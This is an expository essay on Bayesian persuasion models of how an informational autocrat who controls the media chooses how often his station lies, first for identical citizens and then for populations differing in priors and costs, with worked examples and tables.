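# How a ruler who controls the media persuades a diverse population

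## How can a ruler persuade people who know he controls the news?

An informational autocrat is a ruler who stays in power mainly by managing what citizens believe about him, and less by frightening them. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) contrasts this type with the dictators of the twentieth century, many of whom killed or jailed thousands and publicized it. The newer kind of ruler wants people to think he is competent. He holds elections, usually lets some opposition run, talks about wages and hospitals, and hides the violence he still uses, since open brutality would damage that image.

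Citizens can often work out whether their ruler controls a television station. If they assume it will praise him whatever happens, its praise won't persuade them and he gains nothing by controlling it. The economic theory of Bayesian persuasion explains precisely how he can still benefit, even when every citizen reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the station slants its reports.

### Informational autocrats

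Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who first came to power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a nondemocracy. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year also fell, from 59 percent of leaders who took office in the 1970s to 16 percent of those who did so in the 2000s. Human rights groups watch more closely now than they did then, so the real decline may be steeper than these counts suggest. There are glaring exceptions, such as Bashar al-Assad of Syria, under whom the state killed nearly 1,500 people a year up to 2015.

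The two researchers also counted words in the public speeches of seven old-style dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders. Words about violence made up 1.41 percent of the old-style dictators' speeches and 0.51 percent of the informational autocrats'. Words about economic performance made up 0.99 percent of the old-style dictators' speeches and 2.28 percent of the informational autocrats'. In both respects, the informational autocrats sounded much like the democrats. Five informational autocrats are a small sample, but the gap is wide, and it fits the idea that such rulers try to convince people they are competent.

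Some rulers run the main television channels through the state, while others leave the media in private hands and influence the owners. In Alberto Fujimori's Peru, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos paid television stations million-dollar bribes to skew their coverage. In Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew co-opted shareholders in the main media companies, so that newspaper boards did the censoring for him. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary withheld state advertising from critical radio stations until friendly buyers could easily take them over. Quiet methods like these have an advantage over a ban, which is itself evidence that the ruler has something to hide. In the formal model in Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, a ruler can bribe the well-informed elite or censor it, and propaganda complements either choice. An incompetent ruler can keep his good reputation this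 way as long as economic shocks are not too large. He may still use some force, and *Political Cycles of Media Repression* (Schulze and Zakharov, 2025) describes modern autocrats who target selected journalists before elections to discipline the media.

In Guriev and Treisman's account, a small, educated elite sees the ruler's failings, and he silences it. His manipulation works only if ordinary people do not detect it, and Gallup surveys suggest many do not. Under Bayesian persuasion, however, the ruler can benefit from slanted news even if every citizen knows it is slanted.

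### Prior, posterior and threshold

Suppose for now that all citizens are alike. The ruler is competent in the good state and incompetent in the bad state, but citizens cannot see which state they are in. Each citizen has to decide whether to support him. If she knew the state, she would support him only in the good one.

A citizen's prior is the probability she gives to the ruler being competent before she hears the news, and her posterior is the probability she gives to it afterwards. She supports him if her posterior reaches her threshold. *Informational Autocrats, Diverse Societies* (Molavi and Gitmez, 2024) derives this threshold from what she gains and loses by supporting him. She loses an amount c, between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if he is competent and nothing if he is not. Her expected net gain is her posterior minus c, so her threshold is c when she has the same prior as the ruler.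 A citizen with a threshold of 0.5 supports the ruler if she thinks he is at least as likely to be competent as not.

The station reports either good news or bad news. It reports good news with probability σ1 in the good state and σ0 in the bad state. Honest news has σ1 = 1 and σ0 = 0. Any other values are manipulation, whether the station reports good news in the bad state or bad news in the good state.

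Bayes' rule is the formula that takes a citizen from prior to posterior. Write p for the prior and μ for the posterior. After good news,

μ = pσ1 / (pσ1 + (1 − p)σ0).

The top of the fraction is the chance that the ruler is competent and the station reports good news. The bottom is the total chance that the station reports good news. So the posterior is the share of all good news that comes from competent rulers. If σ0 equals σ1, good news is equally likely in both states, so the fraction equals p and the citizen learns nothing.

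### How much the ruler can lie

Suppose the ruler and every citizen initially put the probability that he is competent at p = 0.4, and every citizen's threshold for supporting him is 0.5. With no news, belief stays at 0.4 and nobody supports him. With honest news, everybody supports him when he is competent and nobody does when he is not, so his expected support is 40 percent.

He can do better by lying some of the time. Suppose the station always reports good news when the ruler is competent, and also reports it two thirds of the time when he isn't. Suppose also that there are 100 countries that look the same to the people living in them, 40 with competent rulers and 60 with incompetent ones. Viewers hear good news in all 40 countries with competent rulers and in 40 of the other 60. The ruler is competent in half of those 80 countries, so a citizen who hears good news puts the probability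 that her ruler is competent at 0.5, which is just enough for her to support him. The ruler has everybody's support 80 percent of the time, though he is competent only 40 percent of the time.

Citizens here know that the station lies, how often and why, but not whether tonight's good news is a lie. Their beliefs are even accurate on average, since a citizen who thinks good news is 50% likely to be true is right about the odds. The ruler exploits the fact that she has to answer yes or no, and she gives him the same yes when she thinks the news is 50% likely to be true as when she is certain of it.

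The ruler would like to lie more than this but cannot. The table shows the results for various values of σ0, with σ1 fixed at 1.

| σ0 | Chance of good news | Belief after good news | Expected support | Citizen's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 40% | 1.00 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 60% | 0.67 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 2/3 | 80% | 0.50 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

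Up to two thirds, each extra lie buys extra support, because good news is more frequent and still convincing. Past two thirds there is a cliff. At σ0 = 0.7 the station reports good news 82 percent of the time, but a citizen who hears it believes in the ruler with probability 0.49, just short of her threshold, and she stays home. So does everyone else. At σ0 = 1 the station praises the ruler every night, belief never leaves 0.4, and he might as well have no station. (The tie at exactly 0.5, which the calculation breaks in the ruler's favour, matters very little. If he lies 66 percent of the time instead of two thirds, belief after good news is slightly above 0.5 and he still gets 79.6 percent.)

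The last column shows the citizen's average gain, which shrinks as the ruler's grows. With honest news she supports a competent ruler 40 percent of the time and gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each time, for an average gain of 0.2. With the ruler's favourite rule she also supports an incompetent ruler 40 percent of the time and loses 0.5 each time, so her average gain is zero, the same as if she had never watched the news. This happens because the ruler makes good news only just persuasive enough to win her support, so she would do equally well to ignore it.

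*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the original example, in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially believe there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report whatever he finds. If his investigation always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. The investigation that gets him the most convictions always implicates a guilty defendant and also implicates an innocent one three times in seven. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time, despite knowing that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

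Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that two features of the example hold much more widely, and the ruler's case has both. First, citizens who refuse to support him are certain that he is incompetent, because only an incompetent ruler's station ever reports bad news. If a competent ruler's station sometimes reported bad news too, he could switch those reports to good news, which would win him support more often and make good news more believable. Second, citizens who support him are only just willing to. If they were more convinced than they needed to be, he could lie a little more and still win their support.

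The same reasoning applies whenever all citizens share the same prior p and the same threshold c, with p below c. The ruler's best σ0 is then p(1 − c) / ((1 − p)c), and his expected support is p/c. If p = 0.4 and c = 0.8, he can lie in one of every six chances and gets 50 percent support. If p = 0.2 and c = 0.5, he can lie in one of every four and gets 40 percent. A ruler can therefore lie more when his initial reputation is better and less when citizens are more demanding. If p is at least c, citizens support him without any news.

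### The value function and its concave closure

Checking lying rates one at a time is clumsy, so Kamenica and Gentzkow use a graph instead. The horizontal axis shows the citizen's posterior μ, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the share of citizens who support the ruler. The curve is the value function, v(μ). If all citizens are identical, it is a single step, equal to 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 for posteriors of 0.5 or more.

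On this graph, the ruler's best reporting rule moves belief to 0.5 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2. The average (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0) is 0.4, the same as the prior. Bayes' rule requires this, because a citizen who expected tomorrow's news to raise her belief on average should have raised it today. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint, so some reporting rule can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. Bayes' rule also gives the reporting rule. The probability of good news when the ruler is incompetent is two thirds, which is the probability that he is incompetent given good news (0.5) times the overall probability of good news (0.8), divided by the prior probability that he is incompetent (0.6).

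So instead of choosing a reporting rule, the ruler can choose points on the graph whose horizontal positions have a weighted average of 0.4 and whose heights, with the same weights, average as high as possible. A weighted average of two points always lies on the straight line between them. The line from the point at 0, with height 0, to the point at 0.5, with height 1, passes over 0.4 at a height of 0.8, and no other choice gives a higher average.

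The best heights for all possible priors form a new curve, the concave closure of v. It is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the value function, where a concave curve is one that never dips below the straight line joining any two of its points. It has the shape of a string pinned at the bottom left and top right corners of the graph and pulled tight over the value function. In the example, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the posterior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level. Its height at the prior p is the most support the ruler can expect. Where the closure lies above the value function, slanted news helps him, and the gap at p is how much it helps. At a prior of 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Where the two curves touch, as they do for every prior from 0.5 up, he can do no better than to tell citizens nothing.

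v can have shapes other than a step. If v is concave, the string lies on it everywhere, and informing people cannot raise the ruler's average support and may lower it. If v is convex, curving upwards, the string touches it only at 0 and 1. His best posteriors are then 0 and 1, which only honest news can produce. So even a ruler who cares only about support may want an honest press, depending on how support rises with belief.

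The construction predates its use for persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, game theorists who worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. They were studying what American negotiators might reveal about the country's arsenal by how they bargained.

### More informative news

Economists compare reporting rules using an ordering due to the statistician David Blackwell. One rule is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. In the example, honest news is more informative than the ruler's news, because passing on every good report and changing each bad one to good with probability two thirds produces the ruler's news.

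It follows from this definition that more informative news leaves no Bayesian citizen worse off, judged in advance by her own prior and her own costs. Suppose she has the honest station and a friend has the ruler's. She can copy whatever he does with his news by rolling a die to add the noise to her honest report, then acting as he would. She can usually do better than that, but because the option is always there, her expected gain can't be lower than his would be in her place. This holds for any prior and any threshold, so people who disagree about the ruler's merits can still all welcome a more informative station. The result is about averages, and on a particular night the noisier station may happen to be right.

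Some pairs of rules cannot be ranked. Compare the ruler's station, with σ0 = 2/3 and σ1 = 1, to a stricter one that never reports good news in the bad state and reports it only half the time in the good state. Adding noise to either station's reports cannot reproduce the other's, and citizens can differ over which station they prefer. For the citizen with prior 0.4 and threshold 0.5, the stricter station is worth 0.1 and the ruler's is worth nothing. Her neighbour has the same prior but a threshold of only 0.2, so he supports the ruler when there is no news, and his expected gain is 0.2. Bad news from the ruler's station proves that the state is bad, so he withholds support when he hears it, which raises his expected gain to 0.24. The stricter station is no use to him because its bad news lowers his belief only to 0.25, and he supports the ruler whatever it reports.

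### Commitment and editorial policy

All of this assumes that the ruler keeps to the reporting rule he announced even after he learns the truth, an assumption economists call commitment. In the example, an incompetent ruler must let his own station report his incompetence one time in three, and he loses every supporter when it does. He will be tempted to order good news instead. But citizens who expect him to give in will treat σ0 as 1, keep their belief at 0.4 and never support him, so he is better off if he cannot interfere.

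The usual reading of this assumption comes from Gehlbach and Sonin's *Government Control of the Media*, a 2008 working paper that became a journal article in 2014. A government sets up a news operation, appoints editors and presenters of a certain kind, and leaves the daily choices to them. The reporting rule is this editorial policy. For instance, journalists at one Kremlin-controlled radio station were told to make half of their stories about Russia positive, but nobody in the Kremlin picked the stories. Citizens can learn the policy without reading the instructions, because regular viewers can see a channel's slant and notice when a presenter is replaced. This seems a fair description of routine coverage, but it fits less well when the stakes are highest. Gehlbach and Sonin acknowledge this, noting that the Soviet leadership directly chose the message about the Chernobyl disaster.

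The example also leaves out the time it takes to watch the news. In Gehlbach and Sonin's model, citizens watch only if the news is worth that time. The news in the example is worth exactly nothing to its viewers, so anyone with the least reason to do something else would switch off. To keep viewers, the government has to make the news worth something to them. This makes a large difference for a government that cares only about mobilising people, when the cost of watching is spread evenly over a population in which some never find it worthwhile. With the same prior of 0.4 and threshold of 0.5, the model's best σ0 is zero, which is honest news. With the threshold at about 0.42, barely above the prior, the ruler does best by lying 13 percent of the time in the bad state, compared with 93 percent if the audience is captive.

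In the model, the ruler chooses his editorial policy before he learns whether he is competent, which seems odd for a fact about himself. In Kamenica's example of school grades, a school may know each pupil's ability without harming the theory, as long as employers know the grading policy and the school applies it to a large group whose overall mix of ability is known. But there is only one ruler, and if he knew whether he was competent before choosing a policy, his choice could itself give citizens a clue. The theory fits him best if "competent" means something like able to handle whatever the next few years bring, which he cannot know in advance any better than the citizens can.

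Even if these arguments are unconvincing, the results still set an upper limit on persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender who can commit does at least as well as he would in any other communication game with the same receiver. So no ruler with the same prior, facing the same citizens, could get more than the example's 80 percent from talk alone. Researchers have tested whether rulers who break their promises come close to such limits.

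Apart from commitment, the example's most important assumption is that all citizens are the same. The ruler can raise belief exactly to their shared threshold and persuade everyone. Molavi and Gitmez point out that if citizens' thresholds instead vary around 0.5, good news that raises belief to 0.5 persuades only half of them, because the other half need a higher belief. To persuade the rest, the ruler would have to lie less, so good news would come less often. The example with identical citizens cannot show how he should balance persuading more people against sending good news more often when citizens differ both in what they want from a ruler and in how much they trusted him to begin with.

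## How can citizens who differ be treated as one audience?

Molavi and Gitmez show that if all citizens see the same news, a ruler can combine the problems of persuading each of them into one, even when they differ in both their tastes and their trust in him. The earlier graph of support against belief then applies, with a smooth curve in place of the single step.

### The model

The model has two states, θ = 1 if the ruler is competent and θ = 0 if he is not. It has a continuum of citizens, which means a population so large that no single person affects the total and only shares matter. Each citizen either supports the ruler (a = 1) or does not (a = 0), and her payoff is

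a(θ − c).

This is the same net gain as in the example with identical citizens, but the cost c and the prior now vary from citizen to citizen. Here q denotes a citizen's prior and p denotes the ruler's.

Citizens in the model still disagree only about how much evidence is enough, so it excludes anyone who would oppose even a brilliant autocrat on principle. A citizen's payoff also doesn't depend on what other people do. This omission matters for rallies and protests, where the risk of turning up depends on how many others come.

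The ruler's payoff is the share of citizens who support him, whatever the state. First, each citizen learns her own prior and cost. The ruler knows how priors and costs vary across the population, but he has only one station, so he commits to a single reporting rule that everybody can see. The station then reports good or bad news according to the rule and the true state. Every citizen hears the same report, updates her belief and decides whether to support him. She finds out whether he was competent only after she has decided. (What a ruler could do with separate messages for separate groups is a question for later.)

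### Two kinds of disagreement

A civil servant whose salary depends on the ruling party probably loses little by supporting the ruler, while a shopkeeper who pays bribes to its officials loses a lot. They may agree exactly on how likely he is to be competent and still act differently, and no news report changes how much either one loses by supporting him. Two citizens who would lose the same amount but have different prior beliefs about his competence disagree about the facts. News can bring their beliefs together, and honest news does so completely.

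Citizens with different priors also disagree about how likely they are to hear good news. The ruler, who puts a prior of 0.4 on the good state, expects good news 80 percent of the time from the earlier station, which lies two thirds of the time in the bad state. A citizen with a prior of 0.2 expects it 73 percent of the time. Two citizens who differ only in their costs expect it equally often.

The ruler's expected gain from news depends on the citizens' prior as well as their costs. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the share of citizens who support him equals their common posterior that he is competent. He thinks there is a 40 percent chance that honest news will prove him competent, so he expects 40 percent support from it whatever the citizens' prior. Silence leaves his support equal to their prior. If they share his prior of 0.4, he expects the same support from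 honest news and silence. If their prior is 0.2, he expects honest news to double his support, and if it is 0.6, he expects honest news to lose him a third of his supporters. He therefore wants different news for each of these populations, even though their costs are identical.

Economists often assume that rational people start from a common prior and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that such people cannot openly agree to disagree, so open disagreement among rational people requires different priors. Bayes' rule permits different priors, because it specifies how to revise a belief but gives almost no guidance on which belief to start with. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) suggests where they might come from. There may be too little evidence or historical record for people to have reached a consensus,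 which seems plausible for a new ruler. People may also misjudge how much others know.

### Getting everyone's belief from one person's

The link between citizens' posteriors is easiest to see in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1/4 and a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication. After good news,

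posterior odds = prior odds × σ1/σ0.

After bad news, the multiplier is (1 − σ1)/(1 − σ0). Either way, it depends only on the reporting rule, so the report multiplies the odds of everyone who hears it by the same number. The ratio between any two of these citizens' odds therefore doesn't change.

Now imagine a representative citizen, whose prior is the same as the ruler's. She need not exist. If her posterior is μ, then any other citizen's posterior follows from it:

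citizen's posterior odds = μ/(1 − μ) × [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)].

If the representative citizen's prior probability of the good state is p = 0.4 and the sceptic's is q = 0.2, their prior odds are 2/3 and 1/4. Good news from a station that lies two thirds of the time in the bad state multiplies both citizens' odds by 1.5. The representative citizen's odds rise to 1, a posterior of 0.5, and the sceptic's rise to 3/8, a posterior of about 0.27. If the station lies only a quarter of the time in the bad state, good news multiplies the odds by 4. The representative citizen's odds then rise to 8/3, a posterior of about 0.73, and the sceptic's rise to 1, a posterior of 0.5. In both cases, the sceptic's odds remain 3/8 of the representative citizen's.

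Alonso and Câmara proved that, for any finite number of states and any reporting rule, one person's posterior is enough to work out everybody else's, even for someone who doesn't know which rule produced it. They conclude that disagreement gives the sender no additional ways to move beliefs. Each pattern of posteriors he could produce in a divided audience corresponds to exactly one he could produce if everyone shared a prior.

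The result requires two conditions. The first is that no citizen rules out a state that others think possible. A citizen who is certain that the ruler is incompetent puts the odds that he is competent at zero, and multiplying zero by any number leaves it at zero.

The second condition is that everyone agrees on σ0 and σ1, and so on what each report means. Suppose the sceptic believes the station lies 90 percent of the time in the bad state, when the true figure is two thirds. Good news then multiplies her odds by 1.11 instead of 1.5, leaving them at 28 percent of the representative citizen's odds instead of 37.5 percent. This ratio would change with the reporting rule, so the ruler could no longer infer her belief from anyone else's. This condition looks like the weakest part of the argument when applied to a real autocracy, where the ruler's critics tend to think state television lies more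 than his admirers do.

### A threshold for every citizen

A citizen supports the ruler if her posterior is at least c, which is the same as saying that her posterior odds are at least c/(1 − c). The link between posteriors turns this into a condition on the representative citizen's belief. The citizen's threshold is the value of μ at which

μ/(1 − μ) = c/(1 − c) × [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)].

If the sceptic has a prior of 0.2 and a cost of 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 × (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3, so her threshold is 8/11, or about 0.73. Under any reporting rule, she supports the ruler after exactly the same reports as a citizen who shares his prior of 0.4 but has a cost of 8/11.

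The table shows five citizens' thresholds when the ruler's prior is 0.4, and what each does without news and after good news from the station that lies two thirds of the time.

| Prior q | Cost c | Threshold | With no news | After good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.31 | supports | supports |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | supports, just | supports |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | refuses | supports |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | refuses | refuses |
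| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | refuses | refuses |

That station was ideal when everyone was like the person in the third row, but in this population it persuades only her.

The sceptic and her counterpart with a cost of 8/11 even rank television stations in the same order, because under any rule the counterpart's expected gain is 12/11 times the sceptic's. Alonso and Câmara show more generally that a difference in priors can always be rewritten as a difference in payoffs. They warn that the rewritten payoffs are often hard to interpret, as 8/11 is here, because it combines the sceptic's cost of supporting an incompetent ruler, which is 0.5, with her doubt about him. The combined figure is still enough to predict what she will do.

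### One curve for the whole population

The value function v(μ) is now the share of citizens whose thresholds are at or below μ. If each of the five citizens in the table represented a fifth of the population, v would rise in five steps and reach 60 percent at μ = 0.5. If there is instead a continuum of citizens whose priors and costs vary smoothly, the steps merge into a curve. The curve starts at 0 and ends at 1 because when the representative citizen is certain that the ruler is incompetent, or certain that the ruler is competent, so is everyone else.

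The slope of this curve at μ is the virtual density, h(μ). It measures how many citizens are exactly undecided when the representative citizen's posterior is μ. If h(0.5) = 2, then good news that raises her posterior from 0.50 to 0.51 wins the ruler about another 2 percent of the population.

The virtual density h is all the ruler needs to know about his citizens. His expected support is still a weighted average of the values of v at the posteriors, and the weights and posteriors depend only on his prior and the reporting rule. Citizens affect this average only through v, and v(μ) is the area under h from 0 to μ. So he can find his best reporting rule from the concave closure of v, as if he were talking to the representative citizen alone.

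For example, suppose every citizen has a prior of 0.2 and a cost of 0.5, and the ruler's prior is still 0.4. He can treat them all as people who share his prior and have a cost of 8/11. The formula for identical citizens then gives σ0 = 1/4 and expected support of 55 percent. Good news from that station raises the real citizens' posterior to exactly 0.5, which equals their actual cost. If the ruler shared their prior, he would choose the same σ0 but expect only 40 percent support.

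The ruler needs to know how priors and costs vary together, not just how each varies separately. Suppose half of a population has a prior of 0.2 and half has 0.6, and half has a cost of 0.2 and half has 0.8. If the people who doubt him have the low costs, the two groups' thresholds are 0.40 and 0.64, and a moderately good report might persuade both. If the doubters have the high costs, the thresholds are 0.91 and 0.10, and the population consists of firm sceptics and firm supporters. Separate surveys of trust and costs would give the same results in both cases. The model assumes that everybody knows the joint distribution, which favours the ruler, since people living under an autocrat have good reasons to mislead his pollsters.

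### One peak or one dip

The ruler's next step depends on the shape of h. In a monolithic society, h rises to a single peak and then falls, so thresholds cluster around the peak. In a divided society, h falls to a single low point and then rises, so thresholds cluster towards the ends. Since v is convex where h rises and concave where h falls, v is S-shaped in a monolithic society and concave then convex in a divided one.

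If all citizens share the ruler's prior, each citizen's threshold equals her cost, so h, the density of thresholds, is the same as the density of costs. It has a single peak or a single dip whenever the density of costs does.

If instead all citizens have the same cost and differ in their priors, h is a distorted copy of the density of priors, because converting priors into thresholds stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Suppose that priors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the common cost is 0.5 and the ruler's prior is 0.4. The virtual density h then falls throughout, from 1.5 at μ = 0 to 0.67 at μ = 1, which counts as a single peak at the left-hand edge. Because h is falling, v is concave, so the ruler can't do better than giving no news. With no news, half of these citizens support him.

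The distortion could in principle turn one peak into two, for instance if the density of priors had a long, nearly flat shoulder. Molavi and Gitmez prove that this cannot happen if the density is strictly log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is strictly concave. The farther such a density is from its peak, the faster it falls in proportional terms, so it cannot have a nearly flat shoulder. Gitmez and Sonin (2023) assume the same condition in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a study of propaganda and repression, and consider it mild. Normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1 satisfy it, as do many beta distributions, which statisticians use for quantities between 0 and 1.

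The result holds under a weaker condition than log-concavity. Let γ = [(1 − c)/c] × [(1 − p)/p]. Molavi and Gitmez show that h has a single peak whenever the second derivative of the logarithm of the density of priors stays below 2(γ − 1)² × min(1, 1/γ²). A strictly log-concave density always satisfies this condition, because its second derivative is negative and the bound never is. With p = 0.4 and c = 0.5, γ is 1.5 and the bound is about 0.22, so evenly spread priors, for which the second derivative is zero, also satisfy it.

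It is harder to guarantee that h has a single dip. The second derivative of the log density of priors must exceed 2(γ − 1)² × max(1, 1/γ²), which is 0.5 in the same example. Ordinary log-convexity is enough only when p + c = 1, which makes γ equal to 1. The stretching can also remove a valley in the distribution of priors. With p = 0.4 and c = 0.5, h can slope steadily downward even though the density of priors has a smooth, shallow valley, with the most extreme priors only a tenth more common than those in the middle.

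These tests cover populations that differ in one respect at a time. When priors and costs both vary, the ruler has no comparable shortcut and has to work out each citizen's threshold, then look at the shape of the resulting distribution.

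## What does the ruler do when most citizens think alike?

Most people in a monolithic society have middling thresholds, so the value function v is S-shaped, first convex and then concave. Molavi and Gitmez prove that whenever v has this shape, the ruler's best reporting rule needs only two messages, good news and bad news, and the bad news is always true.

Suppose, for example, that all citizens share the ruler's prior of 0.4 and differ only in their costs, so that each citizen's threshold is her cost. Let h(μ) = 6μ(1 − μ), the Beta(2,2) density. This curve is symmetric, reaches its peak of 1.5 at a threshold of 0.5, and falls to zero at both ends. Under it, 69 percent of citizens have thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75. The area under the curve from 0 to μ is v(μ) = 3μ² − 2μ³.

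### Why the bad news is always true

The concave closure is like a string pulled tight over the value function v. When v is S-shaped, the string runs straight from the bottom left corner until it touches v at a posterior μ̂, then follows v. In the Beta(2,2) society, μ̂ is 0.75.

Between 0 and μ̂ the string is above the curve, so the ruler should never leave the representative citizen with a posterior in that range. Suppose his station sometimes gives a lukewarm report that leaves her at 0.3, where 21.6 percent of the population supports him. He could replace it with two reports, one that takes her to 0 with probability 0.6 and one that takes her to 0.75 with probability 0.4, which still averages 0.3. Nobody supports him at 0, but 84.4 percent do at 0.75, so his average support rises to 33.8 percent.

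Above μ̂ the curve flattens, so the ruler gains by merging reports. Suppose the station has two equally frequent grades of good news, one that moves the representative citizen's belief to 0.8 and one that moves it to 1. Support after good news then averages 94.8 percent. If the station instead uses a single grade that moves her belief to 0.9, support is 97.2 percent.

So the ruler wants one kind of good news, and bad news that lowers a citizen's posterior belief that he is competent to 0. Bad news can do that only if a competent ruler's station never reports it, which means that σ1 = 1. As with identical citizens, he manipulates the news only through σ0.

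Gitmez and Sonin, whose model of propaganda and repression also has an S-shaped value function, interpret the bad news as a scandal that the ruler's control of the media fails to stop, so 1 − σ0 measures how free the media are. The model exaggerates the effect of a scandal because it leaves out people who would support a ruler they knew was incompetent. In the model, the ruler loses every supporter when a scandal breaks, but real rulers usually keep some.

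### The marginal citizen

The ruler still has to decide how often to lie. If good news takes the representative citizen's posterior to μ, it must come with probability p/μ, because her posterior is 0 the rest of the time and the average has to be p. His expected support is therefore

(p/μ) × v(μ),

which is how often good news comes, multiplied by how many people it persuades. More lying makes good news more frequent and less persuasive. Gitmez and Sonin call this a trade-off between intensity and credibility. Here is how it works out in the Beta(2,2) society.

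| σ0 | Chance of good news | Posterior after good news | Share persuaded | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 40% | 1.00 | 100% | 40.0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.87 | 95.3% | 43.9% |
| 2/9 | 53.3% | 0.75 | 84.4% | 45.0% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 0.625 | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| 2/3 | 80% | 0.50 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.40 | 35.2% | 35.2% |

When everyone had a threshold of 0.5, a station that lied two thirds of the time won the ruler 80 percent support, but now it does no better than honest news. With identical citizens, the ruler lost everybody if he lied slightly too often, whereas here each extra lie loses him only the citizens whose thresholds are just no longer met. His support changes so little near the best σ0 that he could lie half as often, or nearly twice as often, and lose little more than a percentage point.

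To find the best σ0 exactly, consider the marginal citizen, whose threshold is equal to the posterior that good news produces. Good news only just persuades her. Suppose the ruler lies slightly less, so that this posterior rises by 1 percent of its value, from μ to 1.01μ. Good news now comes about 1 percent less often, which costs him 1 percent of the support he gets from everybody who believes it, or 0.01 × v(μ). In return, he persuades the people whose thresholds lie between μ and 1.01μ, and there are about 0.01 × μ × h(μ) of them. Molavi and Gitmez describe the loss as the intensive margin and the gain as the extensive margin. The two balance when

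h(μ̂)μ̂ = v(μ̂).

This is also the condition for the straight part of the string to touch v without crossing it. In the Beta(2,2) society it becomes 6μ² − 6μ³ = 3μ² − 2μ³, so μ̂ = 3/4. Bayes' rule then gives the rate of lying that produces this posterior:

σ0 = p(1 − μ̂) / (μ̂(1 − p)).

With p = 0.4 and μ̂ = 0.75, σ0 is 0.1/0.45, or 2/9. The formula is the one for identical citizens, with the marginal citizen's threshold in place of the shared one.

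Dividing both sides of the condition by μ̂ gives h(μ̂) = v(μ̂)/μ̂. Since v(μ̂) is the area under h from 0 to μ̂, the right-hand side is the average of h over that range. So the ruler should keep raising the target as long as citizens are more common at the next threshold than they are, on average, at the lower ones, and stop when they are equally common.

Thresholds become more common up to the peak of h, so the ruler never aims below that peak. He aims his news at someone more sceptical than the typical citizen. In the Beta(2,2) society, the most common threshold is 0.5 and he aims at 0.75.

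The ruler stops raising the target at only one point. Let G(μ) = h(μ)μ − v(μ), the gain from a slightly higher target minus the loss. G starts at 0 and has slope h′(μ)μ, so it rises while h rises and falls while h falls. Once G falls back to zero, it is negative at every higher μ.

In some societies G never returns to zero. The average height of h between 0 and 1 is 1, because the area under it is the entire population. If h(1) is at least 1, so many people need near-certainty that the ruler does best to raise his target all the way to μ̂ = 1, which means reporting honestly. If h falls all the way from 0 to 1, as it did when citizens had the same cost and evenly spread priors, G is negative from the start and he does best to say nothing.

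### Rulers who are already popular

The ruler also says nothing if his prior is at or above μ̂. Suppose, with the same Beta(2,2) thresholds, that he and all the citizens put the probability that he is competent at 0.8. Without any news, 89.6 percent of them support him. Honest news would cut that to 80 percent on average. He could try to win over the sceptics with a station whose good news raises everyone's estimate to 0.9. That news would persuade 97.2 percent of citizens, but it would come only 89 percent of the time, so his expected support would be 86.4 percent, which is less than he gets by saying nothing.

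Any rule with σ0 = σ1 leaves beliefs unchanged. Molavi and Gitmez treat all such rules as σ0 = 1, a station that always praises the ruler. This fits the formula, which gives σ0 = 1 when p equals μ̂. For the Beta(2,2) society, σ0 is 0.08 if the prior is 0.2, 0.22 if it is 0.4, 0.5 if it is 0.6, and 1 from 0.75 upwards. So a ruler lies more as his reputation rises, as he did with identical citizens. Once the prior reaches 0.75, his television broadcasts only praise, and by this measure he is manipulating as much as possible, although the praise affects nobody. A ruler with a prior of 0.4 who broadcast only praise would get 35.2 percent support, when he could have had 45 percent.

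### What "more dispersed" means

To ask whether disagreement restrains the ruler, we need a way to say that one society disagrees more than another. Molavi and Gitmez define one for single-peaked densities. The density h₁ is more dispersed than h₂ if

h₂(μ) = α(h₁(μ)) for every μ,

where α is some strictly increasing, convex function. In other words, you can draw the less dispersed curve by taking the height of the more dispersed one at each threshold and putting it through α.

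For example, α(x) = 5x²/6 turns Beta(2,2) into the narrower Beta(3,3), whose density is 30μ²(1 − μ)². The peak rises from 1.5 to 1.875, while the density at a threshold of 0.1 falls from 0.54 to 0.24. The density stays at 1.2 at thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.72. Beta(3,3) has more people between those two thresholds and fewer outside them.

Because α is increasing, it keeps the heights of the curve in the same order, so the peak stays where it was. Because α is also convex and α(0) = 0, it multiplies taller parts of the curve by larger factors. The total population is the same, so everyone added near the peak has to come from the tails. The definition cannot rank two societies whose peaks are at different thresholds, which is one limit on what follows.

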